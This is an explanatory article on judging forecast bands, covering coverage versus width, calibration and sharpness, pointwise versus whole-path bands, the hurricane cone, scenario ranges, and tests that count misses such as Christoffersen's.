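# Judging forecast bands: coverage, width, and why a narrow band can mislead

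## What a forecast band claims

A forecast band is a lower and an upper limit between which a future outcome should fall with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% probability that inflation next year will lie between 2% and 4%. Central banks issue such forecasts for inflation, and meteorologists issue them for temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Statisticians usually call the band a prediction interval. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) lists other names, including forecast limits, prediction bounds and the less apt "confidence interval".

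The older habit is to give a single number, called a point forecast, with no indication of how far off it may be. Chatfield describes a sales manager who wants one target figure for demand and has no patience for a range. The manager must still decide how much stock to make, and a single figure doesn't help in weighing the risk of tying up money in inventory against the risk of losing sales. With a band, the manager can at least plan for demand at either end.

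Most bands summarize a probabilistic forecast, which Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting*, define as a probability distribution over future quantities or events. The distribution assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. A band gives only two points of the distribution and the probability that the outcome falls between them.

### From a distribution to a band

The two endpoints of a central forecast band are quantiles. The outcome has a 5% probability of falling below the 5% quantile and a 95% probability of falling below the 95% quantile. A central 90% band runs from one to the other, leaving a 5% chance of a miss on each side. A central band with any other stated probability also splits the remaining probability equally between the two sides.

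In weather forecasting, the distribution often comes from a computer model that meteorologists run many times from slightly different starting conditions. They treat the results as a sample, sort them, and read off the quantiles. The rule is to multiply the number of values by the quantile level, round up, and take the value at that place in the list. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give an example with eleven values (1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 12, 15), where the 90% quantile is the tenth value, 12. The same rule puts the 5% quantile at 1 and the 95% quantile at 15, so the central 90% band covers the full range of the list. Estimating quantiles near the ends of a distribution takes many more than eleven values.

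The central band, which leaves equal probability in the two tails, is the choice Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) call ubiquitous. *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, their paper, distinguishes it from the shortest interval, which is the narrowest that holds the stated probability, and from the modal interval, for which the forecaster fixes the width and then looks for the position that captures the most probability. The central and shortest bands coincide for a symmetric bell-shaped distribution but can differ a lot for a lopsided one. Suppose a waiting time averages ten minutes and follows an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones rare. The central 90% band runs from about half a minute to 30 minutes, while the shortest runs from 0 to 23. Both hold 90% of the probability, so a reader who compares their widths should first check that the forecasters built them in the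 same way.

When forecast errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the band is simple to calculate. Its limits are the point forecast plus and minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the errors (their typical size). NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* puts the 5% and 95% points at −1.645 and +1.645 standard deviations, so the multiple for a 90% band is 1.645. According to Chatfield, for this formula to work, the point forecast must not be consistently too high or too low, and the errors must be at least roughly normal, which the forecaster ought to check.

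### A band for one outcome, not for an average

Calling a forecast band a "confidence interval" is confusing because that term means a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a long-run average. A forecast band is a prediction interval, which is a range for a single outcome that has yet to happen.

For example, if 100 rolls of a die average 3.5, a 90% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 3.2 to 3.8. After 10,000 rolls with the same average, the interval narrows to about 3.47 to 3.53. But however many rolls there have been, a 90% band for the next one must include all six faces, because any five together have a probability of only 83%.

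As MathWorld's *Prediction Interval* explains, a prediction interval has to allow for both the forecaster's imperfect knowledge of the underlying quantities and the random variation of the outcome itself. More data reduce only the first. Suppose the outcomes are normal with a known standard deviation σ, and the forecaster has estimated their average from n past values. The 90% confidence interval for the average has a half-width of 1.645 × σ/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. The 90% prediction interval has a half-width of 1.645 × σ × √(1 + 1/n), which never falls below 1.645 × σ. With 100 past values, the prediction interval is about ten times as wide as the confidence interval. A reader who mistook the confidence interval for a forecast band would then find only about 13% of outcomes inside it.

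### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A band's nominal coverage is the probability that the forecaster attaches to it. This is the coverage the forecaster intends, and the forecaster can choose any figure. Empirical coverage is the share of past outcomes that fell inside their bands. If a forecaster issued 200 bands at 90% and 168 outcomes fell inside, nominal coverage is 90% and empirical coverage is 84%.

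A forecaster who states 90% expects to miss one time in ten, so a single hit or miss is hardly evidence of skill or fault. Even over many outcomes, the observed hit rate will seldom match the stated figure exactly. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues treat a band's coverage as a random quantity, because it depends on which past cases the forecaster happened to have when setting the width. The finite number of test cases adds further noise. "Undercoverage" is therefore best kept for a shortfall larger than chance explains.

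Coverage is one part of calibration, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define as statistical consistency between the forecast distributions and the observations. This means that events given a 90% probability should happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for 50% or 5%. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, and the natural measure of a band's sharpness is its width. The blog post *gneiting on calibration and sharpness* (2019) compares calibration to unbiasedness in an estimator and sharpness to precision.

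Gneiting and colleagues stress that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. Anyone can therefore measure a band's width on the day the forecaster issues it, but judging its calibration requires a run of outcomes. For forecasts of next year's inflation, collecting 20 outcomes takes 20 years.

The delay between a forecast and its outcome also affects forecasters. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners reward an informative forecast as soon as they hear it, but can reward accuracy only once the outcome is known. They suggest that this timing may push people towards narrow estimates.

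### Three forecasters, one label

To illustrate these terms, suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Three forecasters each issue a band centred on zero and label it "90%". The narrow band extends 0.82 either side of zero, the middle band 1.645, and the wide band 3.29.

The true coverage of each band is the area under the bell curve between its limits. NIST lists the area from zero to a given point, and since the curve is symmetric, doubling it gives the area of the whole band. The listed area is 0.29389 at 0.82 and 0.49950 at 3.29, so the two bands cover about 59% and 99.9%, respectively.

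| Forecaster | Limits | Width | Stated probability | Outcomes inside | Misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | −0.82 to +0.82 | 1.64 | 90% | about 59% | 412 |
| Middle | −1.645 to +1.645 | 3.29 | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| Wide | −3.29 to +3.29 | 6.58 | 90% | 99.9% | 1 |

Coverage is not proportional to width. Halving the width of the middle band lowers coverage by 31 percentage points, while doubling it raises coverage by only about 10, because the bell curve holds most of its probability near the centre and little in its tails.

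All three forecasters may have used the same formula. One who multiplies 1.645 by a standard deviation of 0.5 gets the narrow band, and one who multiplies it by 2 gets the wide band. Both calculate correctly but misjudge the size of their own errors. Neither band is bad in itself, but its limits don't match its label. The narrow band would be correct if labeled 59%, and the wide one if labeled 99.9%.

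A reader cannot see this on the day the bands are issued. All three have the same label, and the narrowest seems to come from the best-informed forecaster. The first outcome will probably not help, since it has a 59% chance of landing inside all three bands. The problem becomes clear only as outcomes accumulate and the narrowest band misses about four in ten, rather than the one in ten its label implies.

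### Two useless extremes and the aim between them

If a reader cared only about coverage, a forecaster could always satisfy them by making the band wide enough. An essay co-written by Mandelkern gives the example of someone who puts the population of the United Kingdom between 1 million and 1 billion, which is certain to be right but useless. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues make the same point with a prediction of 0.7 ± 100.

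Milder versions occur in real research. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), the researchers predicted the size of a gap for each of 100 test cohorts and put a band around each prediction. Ninety-eight of the 100 true gaps fell inside their bands, but the bands were about 0.936 wide, which is large compared with the gaps. Any prediction within 0.468 of zero had a band that included zero, and the researchers concluded that the bands gave almost no information about whether a gap was close to zero.

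If width were all that mattered, the best band would have no width. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) describes such a forecast, with all its probability on one point, as perfectly sharp and probably badly calibrated. If the quantity being forecast is continuous, the forecast will practically never be exactly right, so its coverage is zero.

Yaniv and Foster imagine a forecaster choosing among "5%", "4–6%" and "2–20%" for next year's inflation. Each wider range is more likely to be right but less useful. Researchers therefore tend to report both coverage and average length. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, name these as the usual criteria for conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the width of a band from past errors. The two figures don't determine how much coverage a reader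 should give up for a narrower band.

In 2007, Gneiting and colleagues proposed what has become the standard answer: the forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. "Subject to" is a term from optimisation that introduces a condition any solution must meet. Here the condition is calibration, and sharpness ranks only the forecasts that meet it, so a narrower band cannot make up for poor calibration. Of the three forecasters above, only the middle one meets the condition. The narrow one fails because 59% is far from the labelled 90%. The wide one also fails, at 99.9%, although many readers would forgive that error more easily.

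Ranking by sharpness starts to matter when forecasters know different things. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in the outcomes comes from something that a better-informed forecaster can observe in advance. That forecaster can move the centre of the band from case to case, leaving errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A band of ±0.82 around the moving centre then covers 90% of outcomes. This band is as wide as the narrow forecaster's, but it is calibrated. The middle forecaster is also calibrated, but with a band twice as wide, so the better-informed forecaster ranks higher for sharpness. Gneiting and Katzfuss later account for this by calling for the sharpest calibrated forecast "on the basis of the available information set". The 2007 paper makes a similar comparison with four simulated forecasters.

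The G7 study follows this aim for economic forecasts, and *Radar Maxima* (2025) follows it for heavy rainfall. The rainfall study measures sharpness differently because its forecasts are probabilities of an event, such as rain above 5 mm an hour, and have no width. In that study, sharpness means how much the probabilities vary, and the sharpest possible forecasts are all 0 or 1.

Gneiting and colleagues also conjectured that a forecaster who fully achieves the aim has found the ideal forecast, which matches the true distribution of outcomes. They deliberately stated this loosely because they did not know how strict the calibration had to be. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) argues for a demanding version called autocalibration, which requires that the outcomes on all the occasions when a forecaster issues a particular distribution follow that distribution.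 This is much harder to achieve than 90% coverage averaged across all occasions.

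## Settling what the band is supposed to contain

To count hits and misses, a reader has to know what counts as a hit, and charts often leave this unclear. Suppose a chart shows monthly inflation for the coming year with a shaded band marked "90%". This could mean that each month's figure has a 90% probability of landing in the band, or that all twelve figures have a 90% probability of landing there together. The edges of the band may be quantiles, or just the highest and lowest of a few scenarios.

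### One date or the whole path

The stated probability of a pointwise band applies to each date separately, while that of a path band applies to the whole trajectory staying inside. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of users who need one or the other. A manufacturer monitoring a furnace wants to know, minute by minute, whether the temperature is abnormal, so a pointwise band is enough. A dam manager scheduling a week of water releases needs a path band, which covers all seven days together.

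Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% pointwise band for each of twelve months, and the errors in different months are independent. The probability that all twelve outcomes fall inside the band is 0.9^12, or about 28%. This probability drops quickly as the number of dates grows, from 66% for four dates to 8% for 24 and 0.4% for the 52 weeks of a year.

The band in this example is correct for each month taken separately, and on average 1.2 months in twelve fall outside it. But a plan that fails if any one month falls outside the band has a 28% chance of success, and the planner may believe the chance is 90%.

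### How correlation changes the figure

Forecast errors are rarely independent from one month to the next. If inflation in March is higher than expected, April's figure probably will be too. This correlation bunches the misses into fewer paths, which leaves more paths with none. The average number of misses stays the same, since each month still has a 10% chance of one. In the extreme case where all twelve errors are always equal, 90% of paths have no misses and 10% have twelve.

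The table gives the intermediate cases for normally distributed errors, assuming the same correlation between every pair of months.

| Correlation between months | Paths that stay inside a 90% pointwise band for twelve months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 1 | 90% |

For normal errors centred on the forecast, 28% is also the minimum path coverage under any pattern of correlations. Other distributions can give lower coverage. If misses on different dates never coincide, path coverage over two dates is 80%, slightly below the 81% for independent errors. Over ten such dates, every path has exactly one miss, so path coverage is zero.

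*Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (2026) tested 90% bands for the output of a wind asset, revised at 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. Bands made by joining the quantiles for each time step contained the whole path only 28% to 51% of the time. The forecasts run in five-minute steps, so even at 6 p.m. 72 steps remain in the day, and if the errors had been independent, almost no path would have stayed inside. Correlation between the errors evidently raised coverage a great deal, but left it far below 90%. The best of the paper's bands designed for whole paths contained the path 74% to 88% of the time.

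Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that a reader cannot work out the path coverage from the pointwise bands without further assumptions. Infinitely many joint distributions have the same distribution on each date but give different probabilities for events that depend on several dates. For example, if a company's loss on each of two days is normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million, the daily bands are the same however the two losses are related. But the probability that the losses total more than £2 million is 16% if they are always equal, 8% if they are independent, and zero if they always cancel out.

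A forecaster can supply the missing information by publishing a set of simulated paths, but many don't. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed recent time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones, and found that two-thirds produce only a single number or a separate distribution for each date.

### Widening a band to hold the whole path

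The simplest way to turn pointwise bands into a path band is the Bonferroni correction. It works because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of a miss on each date. For a 90% path band, that sum must be no more than 10%. Dividing this equally among twelve dates allows each a 0.83% chance of a miss, or 0.42% in each tail. Under a normal distribution, this raises the half-width from 1.645 to 2.64 standard deviations, making the band about 60% wider.

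If the errors are independent, the wider band contains 90.4% of paths, close to the forecaster's 90% target. If they are correlated, it contains more. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of months, it contains about 97%, and a half-width of 2.10 would have been enough for 90%. The Bonferroni correction is therefore safe but can make the band wider than necessary. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) raises this objection to Bonferroni bands for time series, where correlation is common.

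A forecaster who has a set of simulated paths can avoid some of this extra width with a procedure described by Perez-Diaz and colleagues. For each path, the forecaster finds the largest deviation from the centre on any date, measured in units of the typical spread on that date. The forecaster then takes the 90% quantile of these largest deviations and multiplies it by the typical spread on each date to set the band's distance from the centre. If the simulations are realistic, the band is only as wide as it needs to be, because the simulated paths already contain the correlation between dates.

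Past forecast errors can replace simulated paths. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used them to build 90% bands for 96-step paths, with six forecasting models and six datasets that included electricity transformer readings and Beijing weather. This is a conformal method, which a later section explains. They took the largest error along each past path and set the band by the 90% quantile of those errors. They measured all errors on the same scale in one version. In the other, a small neural network estimated how uncertain each forecast was, and the band widened or narrowed to match.

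| Version | Paths wholly inside | Mean width of path band | Mean width of pointwise band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale for all errors | 88.5% | 4.916 | 2.126 |
| Scale estimated for each forecast | 90.1% | 5.875 | 2.276 |

The version with estimated scales came closer to 90% for all six models, but its bands were about 20% wider on average. The last column gives the widths of 90% pointwise bands from the same two approaches, which each covered 89.8% of single outcomes. The bands meant to cover the whole path were 2.3 times as wide as the pointwise bands in one case and 2.6 times as wide in the other. With normal errors, even a Bonferroni correction for 96 dates would only double the width, so large errors were presumably more common in these series than in a normal distribution.

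Each dataset contains several series, and Liang and colleagues set the 90% for these path bands separately for each series. The probability that all the series stay inside their bands together is lower, for the same reason as with dates. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) also aims to cover the whole trajectory, while allowing uncertainty to differ between near and distant dates.

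### The hurricane cone

The forecast cone on US hurricane maps shows how much can depend on exact wording. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters draw a circle around the storm's expected position at each of eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. They size each circle so that two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years fall inside it. The cone is the area the circles sweep out along the track.

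The two-thirds probability applies to each circle separately. If the errors at the eight lead times were independent, the storm's centre would be inside all eight circles only 4% of the time. Yet the National Hurricane Center (2024) reported that the entire track stays within the cone roughly 60–70% of the time. The rate is higher partly because the errors are correlated, and partly because a storm that moves in the expected direction but much too slowly stays in the cone even when it is far behind the circle for that hour. The 60–70% figure is therefore of little use for judging when the storm will arrive, and the circles are a better guide.

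In 2026 the National Hurricane Center is also testing a cone made of ellipses. Its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* bases the axes of each ellipse on the 90th percentile of past errors, one axis for speed and the other for direction, and gives a 90% probability that the storm's centre will be inside each ellipse. That figure needs checking, because a storm can miss in either speed or direction. If the two errors were independent and normal, and the axes were exactly those percentiles, an ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time.

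### The range of a few scenarios

Many bands run from the lowest to the highest of a set of scenarios. The probability that such a band will contain the outcome is easy to derive if the scenarios are random draws from the same distribution as the outcome. More precisely, the scenarios and the outcome must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change any probabilities.

Together, m draws and the outcome make m + 1 values. Assuming no ties, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the outcome lies above all the draws with probability 1/(m + 1). It lies below them all with the same probability. The probability that it falls within their range is therefore 1 − 2/(m + 1), or (m − 1)/(m + 1).

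For four scenarios this is 3/5, or 60%. Reaching 90% takes 19 scenarios, and reaching 95% takes 39. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. In the previous section, the 90% band from a list of eleven values covered the full range of the list. By this formula, that range would contain a twelfth value only 83% of the time.

The formula gives the average coverage over all possible sets of draws. Four draws may fall close together or far apart, so the true coverage of their range varies around the 60% average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With nineteen draws, the standard deviation is about 7 points.

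Quantiles from a small set have a similar problem. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) drew 5%–95% bands from 16 weather simulations. The full range of 16 exchangeable draws contains the outcome 88% of the time, and the quantiles lie inside that range. The researchers therefore treated 90% as a reference for large sets of simulations and did not expect their bands to reach it. For a uniform distribution, their way of interpolating the quantiles would give about 79% coverage. A reader who expected 90% coverage from such a band would blame the forecaster for a shortfall that comes partly from having so few simulations.

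Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and weather models often break it. *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2013) gives a 90.5% probability that the outcome falls within the range of its forecasts, the same figure the formula gives for twenty draws. The range actually contained 30.4% of the temperatures and averaged only 1.43°C wide. The forecasts were much closer to each other than to the observed temperatures. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) also found that raw forecasts were very sharp but had too little coverage.

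Liang and colleagues had the same problem with alternative forecasts, which they generated by slightly altering a model's inputs and outputs or by looking up similar past periods. The band between the 5% and 95% quantiles of these forecasts contained 31.4% of outcomes. The spread measured how much the model's answer changed under such alterations, not how far the answer was from the truth.

When each scenario is a whole path, both difficulties apply. The range of nineteen exchangeable paths contains the outcome 90% of the time on any one date. If the dates are independent, it contains the outcome on all of twelve dates only 28% of the time.

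### Scenarios that someone chose

The formula assumes random draws, so it doesn't apply when an analyst picks a high, a middle and a low scenario by hand. It would give 50% for three random draws, but the analyst deliberately chose a high scenario, and only they can say how high they meant it to be.

Suppose an analyst presents growth of 1%, 2% and 3% as the low, middle and high scenarios. If growth is normally distributed around 2% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, it has a 95% chance of landing between the outer two. If the standard deviation is two points, the chance falls to 38%, but the chart looks the same. Calling the outer scenarios "plausible" or "severe" doesn't help, because readers will attach different probabilities to those words.

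The analyst can fix this by assigning probabilities, such as a 10% chance of growth below the low scenario and a 10% chance of growth above the high one. The range is then an 80% band, and readers can check it like any other. Weights on the scenarios themselves are less useful. Weights of 25%, 50% and 25% add up to 100%, but growth will almost never equal exactly 1%, 2% or 3%, so the analyst still has to say which range of outcomes each scenario represents. If the band surrounds a single scenario, its probability may also depend on that scenario's assumptions coming true, which a later section covers.

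### Why checking each date misses faults in the paths

Randomly drawn scenarios can have the right spread on every date and still follow the wrong paths. Pinson and Girard (2012), in *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, criticised the usual practice of checking wind power scenarios separately at each lead time, because this ignores how the values depend on each other over time.

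Their example, which also appears in *Diagnostic approaches for scenarios of short-term wind power generation* (Girard and Pinson, 2014), compares three sets of 51 paths that run up to about three days ahead. At each lead time, all three sets have the same distribution. One set comes from weather simulations. The other two come from a statistical model in which the correlation between two points in time fades the further apart they are. The correlation between neighbouring points is 0.87 in the smoother of these two sets and 0.37 in the more jagged one, so its output jumps up and down in a way that a real wind farm's does not.

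The standard check ranks the outcome among the 51 values at each lead time and counts how often each of the 52 possible ranks occurs. If the outcome and scenarios are exchangeable, every rank should be about equally common. This check can't separate the three sets because it only uses the distribution at each lead time, which is the same for all three. When Girard and Pinson ranked whole paths instead, they could rule out the jagged set but found it difficult to choose between the other two.

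They also computed the energy score, which is the average distance between the forecast paths and the actual path, minus half the average distance between the forecast paths themselves. Lower scores are better. The jagged set scored 1.164 and the smoother one 1.146, a difference hardly larger than the reported standard deviation of each score, 0.014. When they scored the changes from one step to the next instead of the levels, the jagged set scored 0.771 and the smoother one 0.613, with standard deviations below 0.01. The fault is in these changes, so it barely affects a score based on levels.

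A third approach is to pick an event that matters to the user, such as a swing in output of at least half the wind farm's capacity within twelve hours. The forecast probability is the share of paths in which the event happens, and the researchers compare it with how often the event actually happens. For this event, the weather-based paths and the smoother statistical paths separated risky periods from quiet ones equally well, but differed in how closely their probabilities matched the observed frequencies. This is probably the most useful of the three checks for a grid operator, who has to prepare for sudden swings.

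### What to write down before the outcomes arrive

Girard and Pinson also warn that one can often find a measure that favours a given method. A forecaster can often find a favourable definition of the band too. After a miss, the forecaster can say that the band was for the quarterly average, or that the figure has since been revised. The reader should therefore write down five items before any outcome is known. The table fills them in for the 2026 hurricane cone and an invented inflation forecast.

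| Item | Hurricane cone | Inflation band |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Position of the storm's centre | Annual change in consumer prices |
| Horizon | Eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours, each separately | The next twelve months, each separately |
| Level | Two-thirds | 90% |
| Tails | Misses in all directions count equally | 5% above and 5% below |
| Data source | Official forecast errors, 2021–2025 | First published figures; forecast errors since 2010 |

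The target should be specific enough for two people to agree on whether the outcome fell inside the band. "Inflation" is too vague, because there are several price indices, and an annual average can fall inside a band while single months fall outside it. The horizon should be labeled "each separately" or "all together". If twelve monthly bands each have 90% coverage and misses are independent, only about 28% of paths will stay inside all twelve.

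If the band is a range of scenarios, the reader should note beside the level how many scenarios there were and whether they were drawn at random. If they were hand-picked and nobody assigned them a probability, the reader should leave the level blank. Filling it in after some outcomes are known would make the forecast look better or worse than it was.

The tails matter because a band can have the right total coverage while nearly all its misses fall on one side. A business that loses money only when demand is low may care about the lower limit alone.

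The data source includes both the past errors or simulations that the forecaster used to set the band's width and the series that will supply the outcomes. The past errors or simulations show whether the band reflects conditions like today's. Statistical offices revise many economic figures, sometimes for years, and a revision can move an outcome into or out of the band. The reader can use the first published figure or a later one, but has to apply the same rule to every forecast.

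## Counting the misses and seeing where they fall

Once the outcomes are known, the reader can mark each one as a hit or a miss and count the misses to see whether the band misses more often than its label implies. A band can have a problem even when the total is good, so the reader also needs to check when the misses happened and on which side of the band they fell.

### The weight of one miss

A single miss can't prove a band wrong. Pinson, Møller and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, give the example of a forecast that a wind farm has a 50% probability of producing between 1 and 1.6 megawatts. If it produces 0.9 megawatts, nobody can tell whether this is one of the misses a 50% band should have.

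The miss is still evidence that the band is too narrow. In the first section, the narrow forecaster, whose band is half the correct width, misses 41% of outcomes and the calibrated one misses 10%, so a miss is about four times as likely from the first. How much this should change a reader's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. A reader who thought the two equally likely should now be 80% sure the forecaster is the narrow one. A reader who thought only a tenth of forecasters were that narrow should raise their probability from 10% to 31%.

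Hits are weaker evidence than misses. The calibrated forecaster hits 90% of the time and the narrow one 59%, so a hit is only 1.5 times as likely from the calibrated forecaster. It takes three or four hits to offset one miss. Two misses in a row are 17 times as likely from the narrow forecaster if the errors are independent.

### Twenty outcomes

If each outcome has the same probability p of a miss and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k misses in n outcomes is the number of ways to choose k of the n, multiplied by p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). For calibrated 90% bands, p is 0.1, so the probability of no misses in 20 outcomes is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The table compares a calibrated forecaster with two whose bands are too narrow.

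| Misses in 20 | Calibrated (misses 10%) | Somewhat narrow (misses 20%) | Narrow (misses 41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 19% | 21% | 1% |
| 4 | 9% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 96% |

A reader who rejects any forecaster with five or more misses in twenty outcomes will wrongly reject a calibrated one 4% of the time and will almost always catch the narrow one. But the reader will catch the somewhat narrow forecaster, who misses twice as often as promised, only 37% of the time, so twenty outcomes are often too few to detect a moderate error.

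A record with no misses is also hard to interpret. The wide forecaster from the first section has a 98% chance of producing one, and the calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance. A clean record is therefore a reason to suspect that the band is too wide, but it doesn't prove it.

Bank regulators have used a rule of this kind. A bank's value at risk is a one-sided limit, such as the loss its portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, describes how US regulators counted the days when a bank's loss exceeded the limit in the last 250 trading days. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Banks in the yellow or red zone had to hold more capital.

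An accurate limit averages 2.5 misses in 250 days. By the binomial formula, it has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone and about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red one. A limit that losses exceed on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, still has a 44% chance of staying green, so the test often fails to detect inaccurate limits.

### How many outcomes the record really contains

For longer records, a convenient shortcut is the standard error, the typical distance between empirical and nominal coverage due to chance alone. For a 90% band and n independent outcomes, it equals √(0.9 × 0.1/n). With 100 outcomes, this is 3 percentage points, so a calibrated forecaster will usually have between 84 and 96 hits. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outcomes.

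In the first section's example, 168 of 200 outcomes, or 84%, fell inside their 90% bands. The standard error for 200 outcomes is 2.1 points, so the shortfall of 6 points is nearly three standard errors. A calibrated forecaster would have 32 or more misses in only about one of every 200 such records, so this is a case of undercoverage.

These figures assume that misses are independent, which is uncommon in practice. Suppose a forecaster issues bands every week for one, two, three and four weeks ahead. Each week's outcome is then the target of four bands, so a single surprise can produce four misses. A hundred such bands form 25 groups of four. If misses in the same group have correlation ρ, the 100 bands provide as much information about coverage as 100/(1 + 3ρ) independent bands. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the equivalent number to 40 and raises the standard error to 4.7 points. If the four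 bands always miss together, the equivalent number is 25 and the standard error is 6 points.

Related series have the same effect. If a forecaster covers 50 states and misses in different states have a correlation of 0.3 in a given week, the 50 outcomes provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more states barely helps, because even an infinite number would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent outcomes.

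Pinson and colleagues warn that this correlation invalidates the usual significance tests for wind power forecasts made more than one step ahead. They also argue that passing a test doesn't prove that a band is reliable, because a short record may contain too little evidence to reject an unreliable one. They prefer to plot coverage with error bars that allow for the correlation.

A simpler remedy for overlapping horizons is to check only forecasts that don't overlap. Gneiting and colleagues note that ideal forecasts made k steps ahead can have related errors only when they are fewer than k steps apart. A reader checking four-week-ahead bands can therefore keep every fourth one and use the binomial distribution, but 20 weeks of forecasts then provide only five outcomes.

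### When the average hides a failure

Suppose 80 of every 100 periods are calm, with a forecast error standard deviation of 1. The other 20 are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3. A forecaster ignores the difference and always issues a band of ±2.37, labelled 90%.

| Periods | Number | Outcomes inside ±2.37 | Expected misses | Band that would cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 98% | 1.4 | ±1.645 |
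| Turbulent | 20 | 57% | 8.6 | ±4.93 |
| All | 100 | 90% | 10 | |

Average coverage is exactly right, but the band is too wide in calm periods and far too narrow in turbulent ones. In turbulent periods, which are probably when readers most need the band, it misses 43% of outcomes, slightly more than the narrow forecaster does.

The missing property is conditional coverage, or coverage within a group of cases. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most researchers tested only average coverage and assumed errors of constant size, even when that assumption was clearly wrong. He set out to build a framework that also tested conditional coverage.

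### Christoffersen's test

*Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) sets out Christoffersen's two conditions for correct conditional coverage. Unconditional coverage requires misses to occur at the stated rate. Independence requires that past misses give no information about future ones. A 90% band that meets both conditions should have a 10% chance of missing the next outcome, whatever has happened so far.

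To test independence, the reader counts how often a miss follows a miss and how often one follows a hit. Suppose a forecaster has ten misses in 100 outcomes, and another miss immediately follows six of them. The miss rate is 6 in 10 after a miss and 4 in 89 after a hit, or 60% against 4%. If the misses were independent, a single rate of 10 in 99 should describe both cases equally well. (There are 99 pairs of consecutive outcomes in a record of 100.)

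The test compares how well the two descriptions fit, using the logarithm of the probability that each gives to the observed sequence:

- Two rates: 6 ln(6/10) + 4 ln(4/10) + 4 ln(4/89) + 85 ln(85/89) = −23.05
- One rate: 10 ln(10/99) + 89 ln(89/99) = −32.40

The test statistic is 18.7, twice the difference. In a long record of independent misses, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the reader can reject independence. If another miss had followed only one of the ten, the two rates would have been almost equal and the statistic close to zero.

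A similar statistic compares the overall miss rate with the stated 10%. It is zero here because the forecaster has exactly ten misses in 100. The joint test adds the two statistics and compares the sum with 5.99. This forecaster fails the joint test even though average coverage is exactly 90%.

The test compares each outcome only with the one before, so it can overlook longer patterns. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found the test inappropriate for share index futures within the trading day when volatility follows a regular cycle, and used a regression-based test instead.

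Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the record into blocks and check whether the number of misses in each block follows a binomial distribution. Under that distribution, a block of ten outcomes with 90% bands has a 35% chance of no misses and about a 1% chance of four or more. If the 20 turbulent periods in the example filled two consecutive blocks, each of those blocks would have about four misses, and most of the other blocks would have none.

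Short records can also make a flawed model hard to detect. Lopez simulated 1,000 records of daily returns with changing volatility and tested several models' 1% limits on them. One model assumed constant volatility at the correct average level. The test of average coverage rejected it in 21% of simulations, and the joint test in 25%. With only two or three misses expected in 250 days, there was little clustering to detect.

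Christoffersen designed the test for forecasts one step ahead. At longer horizons, misses can cluster even when the bands are good, because the forecasts overlap and one surprise can cause several misses. A reader who applies the test directly to these longer-range forecasts will reject too many good forecasters.

### Counting by side, horizon, period and width

Pinson and colleagues recommend checking the two limits of a central band separately, since too many misses on one side can be offset by too few on the other. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed around the correct centre of each band with a standard deviation of 1, but a forecaster places the centre of each 90% band 0.5 too low and extends the band 1.84 either side. The bands still contain 90% of outcomes, but 9% fall above and 1% below, instead of 5% on each side. If misses were equally likely on either side, the probability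 of at least nine out of ten falling on the same side would be 2%.

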